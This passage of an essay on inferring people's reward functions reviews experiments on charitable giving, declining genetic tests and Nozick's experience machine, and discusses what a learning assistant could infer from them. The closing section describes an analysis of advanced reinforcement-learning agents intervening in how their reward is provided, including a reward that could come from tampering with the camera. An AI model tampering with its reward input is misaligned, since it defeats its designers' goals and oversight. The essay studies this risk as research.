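Crumpler and Grossman (2008) took a more direct approach in *An Experimental Test of Warm Glow Giving*. Each participant got $10 and picked a charity, and the experimenter set aside another $10 for that charity. For every dollar the participant gave, the experimenter took back one of those set aside, so the charity got $10 whatever the participant did. Participants knew this.

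Someone who cares only about the charity's total should give nothing. About 57% of the participants gave something, and the average gift was about $2. If they understood the rules, they gave for some reason other than raising the charity's income, and warm glow is a natural guess.

Every dollar that a participant gave to the charity saved the experimenter a dollar, so the gift was in effect a gift to the experimenter. Tonin and Vlassopoulos (2014), in *An Experimental Investigation of Intrinsic Motivations for Giving*, compared this setup with one in which people could give money directly to the experimenter. Participants gave about as much in both. Some may have enjoyed being generous to anyone, and others may have thought the researchers expected them to give.

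Even a donor motivated purely by warm glow might not want an experience. She might want to feel generous, or she might want to have actually given. Whether she gave is a fact about the world, even if she forgets it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a similar wish, to be the one who relieves a friend's suffering, hard to classify as either egoistic or altruistic. Varying what the charity receives can't show whether a donor wants to feel generous or to have given. An experimenter could test this by asking her to choose between giving $5 and forgetting it, or keeping the $5 and falsely remembering that she gave it.

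Complete crowding out also doesn't show that donors care about outcomes. The participants trust the researchers and expect no mismatch between what they believe and what the child receives, so someone who only wants to believe that the child has books will cut her gift by the same $6 as a pure altruist. The economists' experiments are good at separating caring about the total the child receives from wanting to give, but they aren't designed to separate caring about the total from caring about one's beliefs about it.

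### What this implies for the weight on outcomes

For a mixed reward with weight w on outcomes, the logarithm of a participant's odds of helping is

β[w · ΔO + (1 − w) · ΔE − c]

ΔO is how much helping improves the outcome, ΔE is how much it improves her experience, and c is what she gives up by helping, all measured on the same scale. If a researcher lets her have the experience without helping, ΔE becomes zero, and the log odds that she helps should fall by β(1 − w) times the original ΔE. If they don't fall, either the weight on that experience, 1 − w, is small or helping never improved her experience much.

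For the women with low empathy for Elaine, the log odds of helping fell by about 2.1 when they could leave. For those with high empathy, they rose by 0.8, but this figure comes from only 22 women and has a margin of error of about 2.6 either way. The data are therefore compatible with a true fall in helping from 82% to about 43%. So this experiment alone can't show that w is close to 1, even for empathic people. The repetitions of the experiment make a large weight on relief from watching unlikely when the shocks are mild.

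The economic estimates are more precise, but they measure the weight a donor puts on the total relative to her own gift. In the worked example, that weight is 0.58 out of 0.60, or about 0.97. It equals w only if we assume that she cares about the total because she cares about the world, and about her own gift because of how giving feels. For the reasons above, her choices support neither assumption.

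The experiments support the more limited conclusion that many people will make a sacrifice to help someone even when they don't expect to see the result, and even when they could more easily avoid the sight of the suffering. A reward function that counts only what they'll later see, or how upset they'll be if they keep watching, predicts their behavior badly. The evidence against better moods as a motive is weaker, and the results don't count against the possibility that people help for the comfort of deciding to help. A learning system given all this data should greatly lower its probability for some experience-based rewards and leave its probability for others unchanged.

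### From small favors to large ones

Nearly all of these studies used students or online participants, and the stakes were a few dollars, mild shocks or some hours of their time. Batson's own study with painful shocks shows that the pattern can change when helping is more unpleasant. This is unsurprising if people are rewarded by both outcomes and experiences, because even a weak motive of either kind can be enough when helping demands little.

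The recipients are also mostly strangers, which could bias the results in either direction. People care more about their own children than about Elaine, which raises ΔO. But their children's suffering is also far more painful to watch, and they can't walk away and forget it, so ΔE rises too. The ratio of ΔO to ΔE could therefore go up or down. An assistant can't use an estimate of w for donors to a stranger's child to infer how much a user would pay for her own father to be well and not just cheerful when she visits.

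Results on crowding out don't transfer easily even from one kind of giving to another. *Government Support and Charitable Donations* (De Wit and Bekkers, 2017) combined published estimates and found that an extra dollar of government support reduced private gifts by an average of 64 cents in experiments, but raised them by 6 cents in studies of real donations. One likely reason is that real donors rarely know how much a charity gets from the government, so they usually can't respond when that amount changes. *Is Crowding Out Due Entirely to Fundraising?* (Andreoni and Payne, 2011) found that grants reduced private gifts, but mostly because charities that received grants put less effort into fundraising.

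To study higher stakes, researchers can turn to people who have already made large sacrifices. Law et al. (2026) compare effective altruists, who try to do the most good for strangers with their donations, with "extraordinary altruists", a group that in this line of research includes people who have given a kidney to a stranger. Empathy and reasoning together often best predicted how willing people were to treat everyone's welfare impartially and to make their help do the most good. Someone who chooses a charity by its measured results rather than its thank-you letters is at least paying attention to outcomes, but she may also be unable to feel good about a gift until she has checked that it works.

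## Declining a genetic test: choices about what to know

The daughter's choice about the night nurse changed her father's nights but not her visits. A genetic test is the reverse case, because the person deciding whether to take it already has her genes, and the result can change only what she believes about them. If her beliefs don't matter to her for their own sake, she gains nothing by staying ignorant and might gain something by knowing, because she could plan.

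The best-studied case is Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disorder that slowly damages movement, thinking and mood. Symptoms usually start in middle age, and death follows about 20 years later. Anyone with an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting the gene, and a blood test available since 1993 can nearly always show with certainty who has it. No approved treatment slows the disease. The US Food and Drug Administration aims to decide whether to approve a gene therapy, AMT-130, by May 1, 2027, according to HDBuzz's *FDA sets May 2027 decision date on AMT-130 gene therapy for HD*.

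Most people at risk of Huntington's disease haven't taken the predictive test. Baig, Strong and colleagues (2016), in *22 years of predictive testing for Huntington's disease*, estimated that 17.4% of British adults at 50% risk took it between 1994 and 2014. A 2026 review, *Psychological interventions for individuals affected by Huntington's disease*, gives a range of 17.4% to 24%. Not all the others have declined, since some don't know that a relative has the disease and some can't easily get to a clinic.

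*Prevalence and predictors of medical information avoidance* (Offer, Oglanova and colleagues, 2025) combined many studies and found that a much lower share of people, about 40%, avoided information about Huntington's. But it also counted people's statements about what they would probably do, and people are more likely to say they would take a test than to take one.

### Planning for a healthy life

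*Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* (Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, 2013) is the main study of why people decline. It uses data on 1,001 people in the United States and Canada who knew they were at risk and hadn't taken the test when they joined. Over about ten years, roughly 7% took it, including about 5% of the sample who did so before they had any symptoms. The laboratory fee was $200 to $300, perhaps twice that with the required consultations. When asked why they hadn't taken the test, 20% said cost was an important reason and 8% said time was, but 60% said they preferred to live with uncertainty.

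Clinicians examined the participants about every nine months, and the participants estimated their own chances of having the gene. Those with few signs of the disease put their risk at about 40%, though it was about 50%. Those with unmistakable signs put it at 52% on average, though it was at least 99%, and 11% of them said there was no chance.

Untested people's plans were even more optimistic. People who knew they had the gene were about 5 percentage points more likely to retire in a given year than people who knew they didn't, and about 16 points more likely to make a major financial change. An untested person who planned according to her odds would fall between these two groups. But untested people mostly behaved as if they knew they didn't have the gene, and for most of these choices they did so even when their symptoms put the risk above 90%.

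An outcome-based reward could produce the same behavior if retiring early and staying well is much worse than continuing to work and falling ill. At a 90% risk of illness, it would have to be at least nine times worse. Oster and colleagues asked 300 members of the public whether they'd rather retire too early or too late, and the answers split evenly. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because the survey didn't measure how much worse one option was than the other and the respondents weren't at risk of Huntington's.

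### Hope as part of the reward

Oster and colleagues prefer a model in which people also get something from looking forward to good health, which economists call anticipatory utility. It has two terms:

U = Σ P(s) · u(a, s) + δ · Σ π(s) · u(a, s)

Here s is whether she has the gene, a is how she plans her life, and u is how good that life will be. The first term uses the true odds, P. The second uses the odds she lets herself believe, π, and δ is how much she cares about that belief. This is a mixed reward with w = 1/(1 + δ). If she takes the test, π has to match the result. If she doesn't, she can believe what she likes, but she has to plan accordingly. (She needn't do this deliberately, since ignoring a few twitches might be enough.)

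Suppose her risk is 50% and δ is 0.5. A healthy life she has planned for is worth 10. A life with the disease is worth 0 if she planned for it and −4 if she didn't, perhaps because she spent her last good years at work. If she declines the test, she believes she is healthy and plans accordingly.

| | Later life | Looking forward to it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the test | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 | 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 | 7.5 |
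| Declines | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 8 |

Declining takes away 2 in later life but adds 2.5 in hope, so it's the better choice for her. She declines even though her w is 2/3, which means outcomes count twice as much as beliefs. With a δ of 0.3, the extra hope would add only 1.5, and she would take the test.

In general, the test is worth p(L − 10δ) − C to her if she would plan for good health without it. Here p is her risk, L is what she loses by falling ill without having planned for it (4 in this example), and C is any other disadvantage of the test. If C is zero, she declines whenever δ is above L/10. When the result is of little use to her, she may decline even if she cares little about hope. If L were 1, she would decline with a w as high as 0.9. A treatment that worked best before symptoms began would raise L, so refusing the test would then show a larger weight on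 belief than refusing it does now.

The example depends on self-deception. Someone who can't deceive herself would look forward to a 50% chance of health, and the test would be as likely to double that hope as to end it. Her hope would stay the same on average, so preserving it would give her no reason to decline the test.

A desire for comfort could give someone a reason to decline a genetic test if her comfort doesn't rise in proportion to her odds of being free of the gene. *Experiences of predictive genetic testing in inherited motor neuron disease* quotes a woman, Aileen, who is 70% or 80% convinced that she has the gene for a different fatal condition. The remaining doubt keeps her from being very depressed, and she explains that "not knowing for sure allows me to have hope." Say her comfort is 10 if she knows she's free of the gene, 0 if she knows she has it, and 8 while she thinks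 there's a 20% chance that she's free. Taking the test would give her an average comfort of 0.2 × 10 = 2, compared with 8 if she declines, so she can prefer not to know without deceiving herself.

Oster and colleagues considered a model of this kind and rejected it, partly because it doesn't explain why people underestimate their risk. Klinowski and Paulsen (2013), in *Impaired awareness in Huntington disease*, offer a different explanation, which is that the disease can damage the brain circuits people need to notice their own symptoms. Patients overrate their own abilities while rating other people's accurately. In Oster and colleagues' data, the share of people who reported no risk was highest among those with the most visible symptoms. The self-deception model predicts that this share never rises with risk, but brain damage could well make it rise.

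Brain damage can't explain why people without the gene decline the test. They probably made up at least half of the sample, so even if everyone who took the test lacked the gene, no more than about one in seven people without it took the test.

### Paying not to know

Declining the Huntington's test is free, so it doesn't take a strong preference. In one of the experiments in *Fantasy and Dread*, Ganguly and Tasoff (2016) offered students confidential tests for two types of herpes virus, HSV-1 and the more feared HSV-2, and charged them for declining. According to WGBH's *Why we think ignorance is bliss even when it hurts our health* (2014), every student had blood drawn, so nobody could avoid the needle by refusing, and those who didn't want a test paid $10 and poured their blood down the sink.

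About 5% of students avoided the HSV-1 test, and about 15% avoided the HSV-2 test, so most weren't willing to pay $10 to avoid knowing their results. It is hard, but not impossible, to explain the others' choice in terms of outcomes. A student who learns that she has genital herpes has to either tell her partners or deceive them, and she might pay to avoid that choice.

Some people also turn down money to avoid learning a test result. Oster and colleagues cite a study in Malawi in which 20% of participants didn't collect their HIV results, although the researchers would have paid them to do so.

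### Paying for facts that change nothing

By contrast, Eliaz and Schotter (2010), in *Paying for confidence*, found that people facing a risky decision will pay to learn how likely their choice is to be right, even when the answer won't change what they choose.

Suppose a prize is in one of two boxes, and a player wins it by picking the correct box. The chance that it's in the left box is either 0.6 or 0.9, each equally likely, and she can pay to learn which. She should pick the left box either way. She puts her chance of winning at 0.75 before she pays and will put it at 0.6 or 0.9 afterward, which also averages 0.75. A reward based on outcomes gives her no reason to pay, and neither does a hope that rises linearly with her chance of winning. Eliaz and Schotter attribute such payments to a "confidence effect", a wish to feel surer by ruling out bad news.

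Ganguly and Tasoff let people pay to learn the result of a lottery early, even though they could do nothing useful with the information. People were more likely to pay when the prize was larger. *The demand for and avoidance of information* suggests that getting news about something makes people's beliefs about it matter more to them, so they look for news about things they like thinking about and avoid news about things they don't. This would also explain their choices about the herpes tests.

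People differ in how much they want to know. Kobayashi and Ravaioli (2019) fitted a model of anticipatory utility to individual choices about information, and the parameter values that fitted a person's choices about gains were consistent with those that fitted their choices about losses. A learning system therefore shouldn't assume that all users want news equally.

Curiosity could also explain why people buy useless facts. Someone who only wants to stop wondering wants an experience, and a convincing wrong answer would satisfy her as well as the right one. But she may want to know the truth, and then a wrong answer would not give her what she wants, even if she never found out it was wrong.

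A mixed reward can't represent this second wish. Suppose being right about her genes is worth 1 to her and being wrong is worth 0. She can be right by being healthy and believing it or by being ill and believing it, and the values of these two cases add up to 2. The two cases in which she is wrong add up to 0. But a mixed reward has to give both pairs the same total, whatever the value of w, because each pair contains health once, illness once, the hopeful belief once and the gloomy belief once. A system limited to mixed rewards therefore can't infer that she cares about the truth. It would also have to score whether her belief matches the world.

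It is also unclear why people take the Huntington's test. Baig and colleagues report that when British clinics recorded people's reasons, 70.5% wanted to reduce uncertainty and 57.7% wanted to plan for the future. Many people may therefore take the test for peace of mind, which is also why some decline it, so taking it is not clear evidence of an outcome-based reward.

### Declining for the sake of outcomes

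A woman who wants her children to have money may decline the test because the result could affect her life insurance. US law forbids health insurers and employers to discriminate on genetic grounds, but according to HDBuzz it doesn't cover life, disability or long-term care insurance. In Britain, insurers can ask for the result of a Huntington's test if someone wants more than £500,000 of cover, according to the clinical primer *Huntington's disease*.

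Oster and colleagues doubt that insurance is the main reason people decline the test. Canada's public health care makes a bad result less of a financial threat, yet only about 7% of Canadian participants took the test before they had symptoms, compared with 5% of Americans. But Canadians also buy life insurance privately, so the comparison doesn't rule out insurance.

They also point to people who take the test only after noticing symptoms. In another dataset, 75% of untested people who noticed symptoms went on to take it. In their model, these people no longer have hope to protect, so they have less to lose by testing. But the model assumes that the other drawbacks of testing stay the same. Someone who feared for her insurance also has less to lose once her symptoms are obvious, and she may need a result to claim disability payments. She would therefore take the test at the same point whether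 she had been protecting her hope or her insurance.

Some people avoid the test to protect their families. *A Scoping Review of the Lived Experiences of Individuals With Huntington's Disease* quotes a young adult who was putting off the test because a bad result might "crush" their father and siblings. The family's distress would be an experience for the family, but it is part of the world state for the person deciding. The paper *1993–2014* found that the main reason against testing at a clinic in Genoa was more personal, the difficulty of accepting a bad result.

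Even that reason can be about outcomes. A father might fear that a bad result would leave him too depressed to work or look after his children. *Reasons for and against presymptomatic genetic testing in frontotemporal dementia* (Graafland, Seelaar and colleagues, 2026) reports that people at risk of a different inherited disease mention fear of depression as well as a wish to keep hope. People have to decide based on how they expect to react, though a bad result doesn't always have this effect. *Genetic testing for Huntington's disease* (Hensman Moss, Ireland and colleagues, 2025) includes an account by someone whose positive result became "a great sense of motivation" to travel and pursue other goals sooner.

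Others are waiting until the result is useful. Hensman Moss and colleagues also include an account by a man of 39 who put off the test until he and his partner wanted children. He took it, learned that he had the gene, and began fertility treatment to avoid passing it on. For the two years he waited, his behavior looked the same as that of someone who never wanted to know.

Offer and colleagues found that people who expected stigma were more likely to avoid medical information (a correlation of 0.36), as were those who distrusted the medical system (0.25). The correlation with anxiety was only 0.14. Feelings may still matter, because anxiety can lead one person to avoid a test and another to take it. But these correlations suggest that people who avoid information often worry about how others will treat them, which is partly a matter of outcomes.

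These explanations fit some cases better than others. The herpes results were confidential, and a student who paid $10 to avoid them wasn't waiting for a better time to use them. Most plausibly, some people put some weight on their beliefs, at least when the news might be frightening. That weight can be much smaller than the weight they put on outcomes, for the reasons in the worked example.

Some parents act on both concerns at once. Certain fertility clinics will test a couple's embryos for the Huntington's gene and use only unaffected ones, without telling the at-risk parent whether any embryo carried it. A parent who refuses the blood test but has this procedure protects her child from the disease and keeps her own hope. If her reward function counted only her hope about her own health, she would have no reason to have the procedure.

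## The experience machine: asking people directly

In *The Experience Machine*, the American philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) proposes a thought experiment about a tank in which neuropsychologists can give a person any experiences she likes. They stimulate her brain so that she seems to be writing a great novel or making a friend. She picks her experiences from a large library, two years at a time. In the tank, she loses nearly all knowledge of her own life and thinks the experiences are really happening. Nozick asks whether she should plug in for life.

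Robert Nozick was arguing against the view that only experiences matter to people, and he expected most readers to refuse to plug into the machine. He thought they would want to do things, not just seem to do them. He thought they would also want to be a certain sort of person, and that the question of what someone in the machine's tank was like had no answer. His last reason was that the machine would limit them to a world that other people had made up.

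### A machine with every experience on the menu

Most separating cases count against only one kind of experience. The night nurse at the care home, for instance, counted only against the idea that the daughter wants good visits. The machine can supply any experience, so it's at least as good as ordinary life whatever experiences a person values:

max R_exp(e) ≥ Σ P(e | stay out) · R_exp(e)

The left side is the best experience she could program, and the right side is the average she expects from staying out. Someone who loves her present life could program more of it, with fewer colds. If she wants only experiences, she has no reason to refuse. She also knows exactly what she'd be giving up, so she foresees the mismatch, and it could hardly be larger. (The inequality leaves out what she feels before she plugs in, so a refusal could still be for present comfort.)

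Someone with a mixed reward might accept or refuse the machine. Suppose that, as experience, life in the machine is worth 10 to her and her real life is worth 6, while contact with the world is worth 10 and losing it is worth 0. She refuses if 10w is more than 4(1 − w), that is, if w is above 2/7, or about 0.29. Her refusal would show that w is above 0.29, but not how far above.

The outcomes at stake are also rather limited. Nozick says other people can plug in too, so nobody has to stay out to look after them. He then imagines a "result machine", which produces in the world whatever results a person would have produced herself. Someone who cared only about results and experiences would plug in if she had both machines, because she would lose none of those results and have perfect experiences. Nozick suspects that people would still object, because they want to live their own lives in contact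 with reality. A learning system could represent this wish only if its reward function also depended on whether the person produced the results herself and whether her beliefs matched the world.

### Why people say no

In Weijers (2013), *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, the philosopher Dan Weijers put Nozick's offer to 79 first-year students in marketing and philosophy classes, and 66 chose reality. But many of the reasons they wrote down had little to do with reality. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, Weijers found that 34% of those who refused had rejected some part of the story, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. Another 10% had added something to it, such as finding the machine scary. Excluding both groups leaves 37 refusals and 13 acceptances, so 74% still refuse. However,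 people don't always know why they gave an answer, and some of the 37 may have had the same worries without writing them down.

Someone who wants only experiences could still refuse the machine because of even a small chance that it will fail, as with the mad scientist's hypnosis. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, suggests that people's intuitions draw on years of experience with computers crashing, whatever the story says about the machine. In later versions of the story, he tells respondents that they have already tried the machine, enjoyed it and had no idea they were in it.

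Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the machine with a pill in 2018, and the share of people who accepted rose from 29% to 53%. The comparison can't show how much of this difference is due to distrust of machines, because someone who takes the pill also gives up much less contact with reality than she would in the tank. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the pill changes how people feel without changing how they perceive the world. Like the dog owner's glass of wine, it could cheer someone up while she still knew what was going on. Hindriks and Douven also offered a pill that improves a person's overall functioning, which 89% would take. That pill should improve both outcomes and experiences, so wanting it is no evidence about w.

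People may also fail to imagine what Nozick describes. In *Stumbling on Happiness* (2006), the psychologist Daniel Gilbert argues that nobody can really answer the question, because people would have to imagine a future in which they don't know what they are thinking about now. A woman who pictures herself in the tank may picture herself missing her real friends, and so refuse a sad experience that Nozick isn't offering. Reminding her that she noticed nothing the last time she was in the tank might help, but she would have to imagine a memory she doesn't have. Training in philosophy doesn't seem to solve the problem. In a 2018 study by Guido Löhr, 46% of the philosophers who chose reality had misimagined the case in some way, compared with 39% of the laypeople who chose reality.

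Dread at the moment of choosing can also lead someone who wants only experiences to refuse the machine, much like the motives that Sober and Wilson thought a hedonist could always add. Nozick says that a few moments of distress are nothing compared with a lifetime of bliss, but people put off going to the dentist to avoid such moments. Asking people to choose for a stranger should remove most of this dread, since they aren't the ones getting into the tank.

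The economics paper *Welfare and the Act of Choosing* proposes a way to measure such feelings. People report the mental states they expect from each option, including those that come from making the choice, and researchers use their choices to estimate how much they want each mental state. This could show how much dread contributes to a refusal. But the method estimates only preferences over mental states, so a learning system that relied on it would assume the experience hypothesis from the start.

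The last rival explanation is duty to others. One of Weijers's respondents wrote, "I can't because I have responsibilities to others," and a participant in Löhr's study wrote, "I cannot ignore my husband and son." A learning system should treat these answers as some of the best evidence in the surveys. Löhr's participant would see a perfectly happy son in the machine, so if she stays out because her real son needs her, she cares about more than how he seems. Philosophers who study well-being treat such answers as mistakes, because the question is what would be best for the respondent herself and Nozick tells her not to worry about anyone else. Later versions tell respondents to ignore their families, which makes sense for studying well-being but leaves out the outcomes an assistant would most need to know about.

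### Turning the offer around

The most discussed explanation is status quo bias, an irrational preference for things to stay as they are. Weijers describes an experiment in which researchers gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar at random and let them swap. Only about 10% did. In another study, electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. About 60% preferred the one labeled as their current service, and only 6% preferred the one that a different group of customers already had. People who refuse the machine might similarly prefer their current life because it is the one they already have.

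Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a way to check for this in 2006, which they call the reversal test. If people think a change would be bad, the test is to ask them about a change in the opposite direction. If they reject that too, they should be able to explain why things happen to be best as they are. If they can't, status quo bias is a likely explanation. For the experience machine, the opposite change is to leave a machine that one is already in. The main explanations for refusal then make different predictions:

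| What she wants | Offered a machine | Told she is already in one |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with the world | Stays out | Leaves |
| The best experiences | Plugs in | Stays in, if life outside is worse |
| Her familiar life | Stays out | Stays in |

The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tried this with students in 2010. In his story, as The Chronicle of Higher Education retells it, a man comes to your door, apologizes that your whole life so far has been a computer program, and asks if you'd like to be unplugged. De Brigard gave three groups of 24 students different information about the life outside. Of those told nothing about it, 46% chose to stay in the machine. Of those told they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, 87% stayed. Of those told they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco, half stayed.

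A rough calculation can separate the appeal of reality from the appeal of staying put. It assumes that each shifts the log odds of choosing reality by a fixed amount, and that staying put favors reality in Nozick's version and the machine in De Brigard's. The log odds are ln(66/13) = 1.62 in Weijers's test of Nozick's offer and ln(13/11) = 0.17 in De Brigard's first group. Half their sum, 0.90, is the appeal of reality minus that of the machine's pleasures, and half their difference, 0.73, is the appeal of staying put. Both have a margin of error of about 0.5. Someone with no attachment to her present life would then choose reality about 71% of the time. The calculation also assumes that the two machines are equally pleasant and that the two groups of students are alike, and neither is certain. Still, it shows that people can have both a strong status quo bias and a real preference for reality.

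The Monaco group is the best evidence for attachment. Half of these students stayed in the machine, even though leaving would have given them both contact with the world and a life of luxury. But the students weren't told what would happen to their friends, and Basil Smith argued in 2011 that De Brigard's students may have been trying to keep their relationships. When Smith emphasized that people would have to start over in reality, 71% stayed in the machine, compared with 59% in a similar version by De Brigard.

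In Weijers's own reversed story, a philosopher at a conference visits reality and finds it slightly dull. Most of her friends and family either don't exist there or are in machines of their own, and the man who should be her father isn't the person she knows as Dad. Weijers accepts that she might go back to the machine for the sake of her relationships. He thinks this helps hedonism, because those relationships are only experiences.

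Her return to the machine is weaker evidence than it seems. The father she knows doesn't exist, so she can't do anything for him by staying in reality. If she always wanted him to be well, and not just to seem well, she can't have that outcome in either life. By staying, she would gain only contact with a world full of strangers. Her return shows that she puts some value on the experience of having her father around, but not that this was all she wanted when she believed he was real.

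A learning system also has to handle people's attachment to the lives they have. If it treats the attachment as an error, as Weijers does, it should include it in its model of how people choose and leave it out of the reward. The attachment belongs in the reward if people really value keeping the lives they have, and their answers about the experience machine are consistent with either interpretation.

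De Brigard's later book chapter, *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), adds risk aversion to status quo bias as an explanation for why people refuse the machine. He also points to virtual worlds such as Second Life, where users find meaning in simulated experiences. These users are a less informative case than people in the machine, because they know the world is virtual and most of the people they meet there are other users, so the friendships they form are usually real.

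### Deciding for Boris

Weijers designed a version in which neither life was the status quo. A stranger called Boris discovers that he has been moved in and out of an experience machine all his life and has spent half of it inside. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened there. He must now choose one kind of life for good, and he won't remember choosing. Weijers asked "what is the best thing for Boris to do for himself", and 54.5% of about 80 students picked the machine.

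The slides *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018) break down the change from Nozick's version. Rewriting the story to remove distractions raised the share choosing the machine by 16 percentage points. Making the choice about a stranger added 12 points, and splitting Boris's past between the two lives added another 12. Hedonists take results like these to mean that there is no widespread intuition in favor of reality, according to *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being* (Stevenson, 2018). Given the sample size, the 54.5% figure has a margin of error of about 11 points, so it is best read as an even split.

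Advice to a stranger such as Boris may not show what the respondent wants for herself. *The experience machine and the expertise defense* (2019) mentions that some people who reject the machine for themselves would still advise a stranger to enter it. Researchers have taken this as a sign of bias, and it may be one, but people also recommend dishes they wouldn't order. A respondent may think Boris would be better off in the machine and still not want that for herself. A system trying to learn what its user wants should therefore give her advice to Boris less weight than her own choice.

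Richard Rowland's *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (2017) points out that Boris's life in the machine is far more enjoyable than his real one, so someone who valued both pleasure and reality could still send him there. Rowland made the two lives equally happy and asked 81 people online about the new version, and this time 73 chose reality. Boris can't keep his old life either way and the machine is perfectly safe, so attachment to the status quo and distrust of the machine are poor explanations for this result.

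The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that respondents couldn't say the two lives were equally good, and that this severely undermines the study. Rowland anticipates this objection, noting that respondents also had to explain their choice and only one of the 73 said it made no difference. A more serious problem is that Boris gives up nothing for reality. Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine thought experiment has many problems*, call this kind of extra a "freebie" and argue that it distorts people's judgment. Even someone who thinks there is only a 1% chance that reality matters has a reason to choose it when they can have it without a sacrifice. With a mixed reward, the experience term cancels, so choosing reality shows that w is above 0 but not by how much.

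The log odds of choosing reality are about 2.2 in the version where the lives are equally happy and −0.2 in the version where the machine is much more enjoyable. So the extra enjoyment lowers the log odds by about 2.4, slightly more than enough to cancel the preference for reality. That's roughly what we'd expect if people had mixed rewards, as Rowland suggests. But we still can't work out w, because "vastly more enjoyable" isn't a quantity, and because one survey was of students and the other of online workers.

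### Who would plug in

Weijers later asked 140 Americans online to imagine themselves in 2062 with a single chance to enter an experience machine permanently. Each machine serves one person, who meets "enhanced versions" of her favorite people but nobody real. He told participants to ignore the effects on family and friends, and 42% said they should accept, compared with the 16% of students who accepted Nozick's original offer.

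He told another 101 people that their families and friends had all moved into separate machines. They could never see these people again, in reality or in a machine, but if they plugged in, they would seem to see them. This time 68% said they should accept. Weijers concludes that losing existing relationships makes reality about half as valuable. The result would fit people who want real contact with their families and have less reason to stay in reality once it's gone. It would also fit people who only want the experience of company, because reality has become much lonelier. To distinguish these two explanations, he could have added a version in which convincing impostors replace the family in reality. Someone who wants only the experience of company would be happy with them if she could forget they were impostors.

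The slides also compare people who would plug in with those who wouldn't. In the first survey, each extra point of interest in virtual reality, on a seven-point scale, went with about 1.6 times the odds of plugging in. People who had recently felt depressed and people who disliked ambiguity and disagreement were also more likely to accept. Weijers warns that some of these links may be due to chance, because he tested many traits without correcting for the number of tests. In the second survey, neither interest in virtual reality nor feeling depressed clearly predicted the answers.

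Even if the link with depression is real, depressed people may care about the world as much as others do. Someone whose days are miserable has more to gain from the machine. In the earlier example, if her real life were worth 1 as experience instead of 6, she'd plug in at any w below 9/19, or about 0.47. A learning system that ignored how she felt would wrongly attribute her choice to a low w instead of her unhappiness.

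### What a learner could take from the answers

Suppose a system asks its user whether she would enter Nozick's experience machine, and that 95% of people who want outcomes would refuse. If only 12% of people who want experiences would refuse, her refusal multiplies the odds that she wants outcomes rather than experiences by about 8. If distrust, dread and attachment raise that 12% to 60%, her refusal multiplies the odds by only about 1.6. At that rate, an acceptance would multiply the odds that she wants experiences by 8 (0.40/0.05). Distrust, dread and attachment all make people more likely to refuse, so they weaken the evidence from a refusal much more than the evidence from an acceptance.

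In De Brigard's version, attachment to one's present life favors staying in the machine, so the informative answer is to leave. Someone who would refuse to enter a machine and would also leave a pleasant one can't be choosing out of attachment to her present life both times. Weijers gave each student only one scenario, so we can't tell from his results how many people would give both answers.

The answers are also hypothetical, though this may matter less than it seems. *Experimental methods revisiting* argues that paying participants according to their choices can reduce noise or backfire, depending on the context. The larger worry is that people can't predict what they'd do. Smith objected that filling in a questionnaire is nothing like facing the decision. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that people may judge more rationally when they aren't caught up in the moment. That's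 a reasonable answer if the aim is to find out what is good for people, but it's less useful when a system has to predict what its user would choose with the tank in front of her.

Even a sincere answer about whether she would plug in combines every part of her life, including her work, friendships, knowledge and pleasures, into one choice. A system can't work out from it how much she'd pay for her father to be well when she isn't visiting. She might plug in after his death even though, throughout his life, she wanted him to be well. Asking about one part of her life at a time, with a specific price, would be more useful.

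Gonzalo Arrieta and Lukas Bolte designed an experiment like this with real money. In their registered plan, *Red or Blue Pill?* (2023), participants make decisions for another participant, called Alex. Alex would like two economics books with handwritten notes to him from their authors, but he could instead get the same books with fake notes, and he can't tell the difference. Participants say how much they'd take from Alex's bonus payment to get him the real notes, both when he'll learn which he has and when he won't. If they think only his beliefs matter, they should take nothing when he won't learn whether the notes are real.

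*What You Don't Know May Hurt You*, Arrieta Zefferino's abstract of a talk on experiments of this kind, reports that 42% of participants treated a person's welfare as independent of what he believes, 22% treated it as depending only on his beliefs, and 29% cared about both. Participants were choosing for someone else, so using these results to estimate what they want for themselves requires assuming that people choose for others as they would for themselves. Arrieta and Bolte state this assumption openly. Someone who pays for Alex's real notes may also just like knowing that he has them. But the stakes are real, the participant foresees the mismatch between belief and reality, and nobody has to imagine being in a tank. If people do choose for themselves in the same way, a system that gave every user the same w would be badly wrong about many of them.

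## The box and the vault: how a learning system breaks the tie

When a person's choices fit two reward functions equally well, a training algorithm still has to produce one system, and that system will do one thing or the other when appearances differ from the facts. Some inductive bias has to determine which it does, because the data don't distinguish between the two reward functions. AI researchers have studied this with two thought experiments in which the learner is a machine and we know what its designers wanted.

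### A number on a box

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) analyzes an idealized agent that has to work out its goal from what it observes. Michael Cohen explains the argument in the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. In the example, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly measures how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number in the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward. Through reinforcement learning, the agent learns which actions lead to high reward and then takes them.

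The magic removes the usual difficulty of defining a good world, because an agent that tries to raise the number on the box does good things by assumption. But nobody has told the agent what determines its reward, and at least two hypotheses fit. Its reward could be the number on the box (the distal model, which corresponds to an outcome-based reward) or the number in front of the camera (the proximal model, which corresponds to an experience-based one). If nothing has ever come between the box and the camera, both models predict every past reward exactly, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and a longer record of this kind won't change it.

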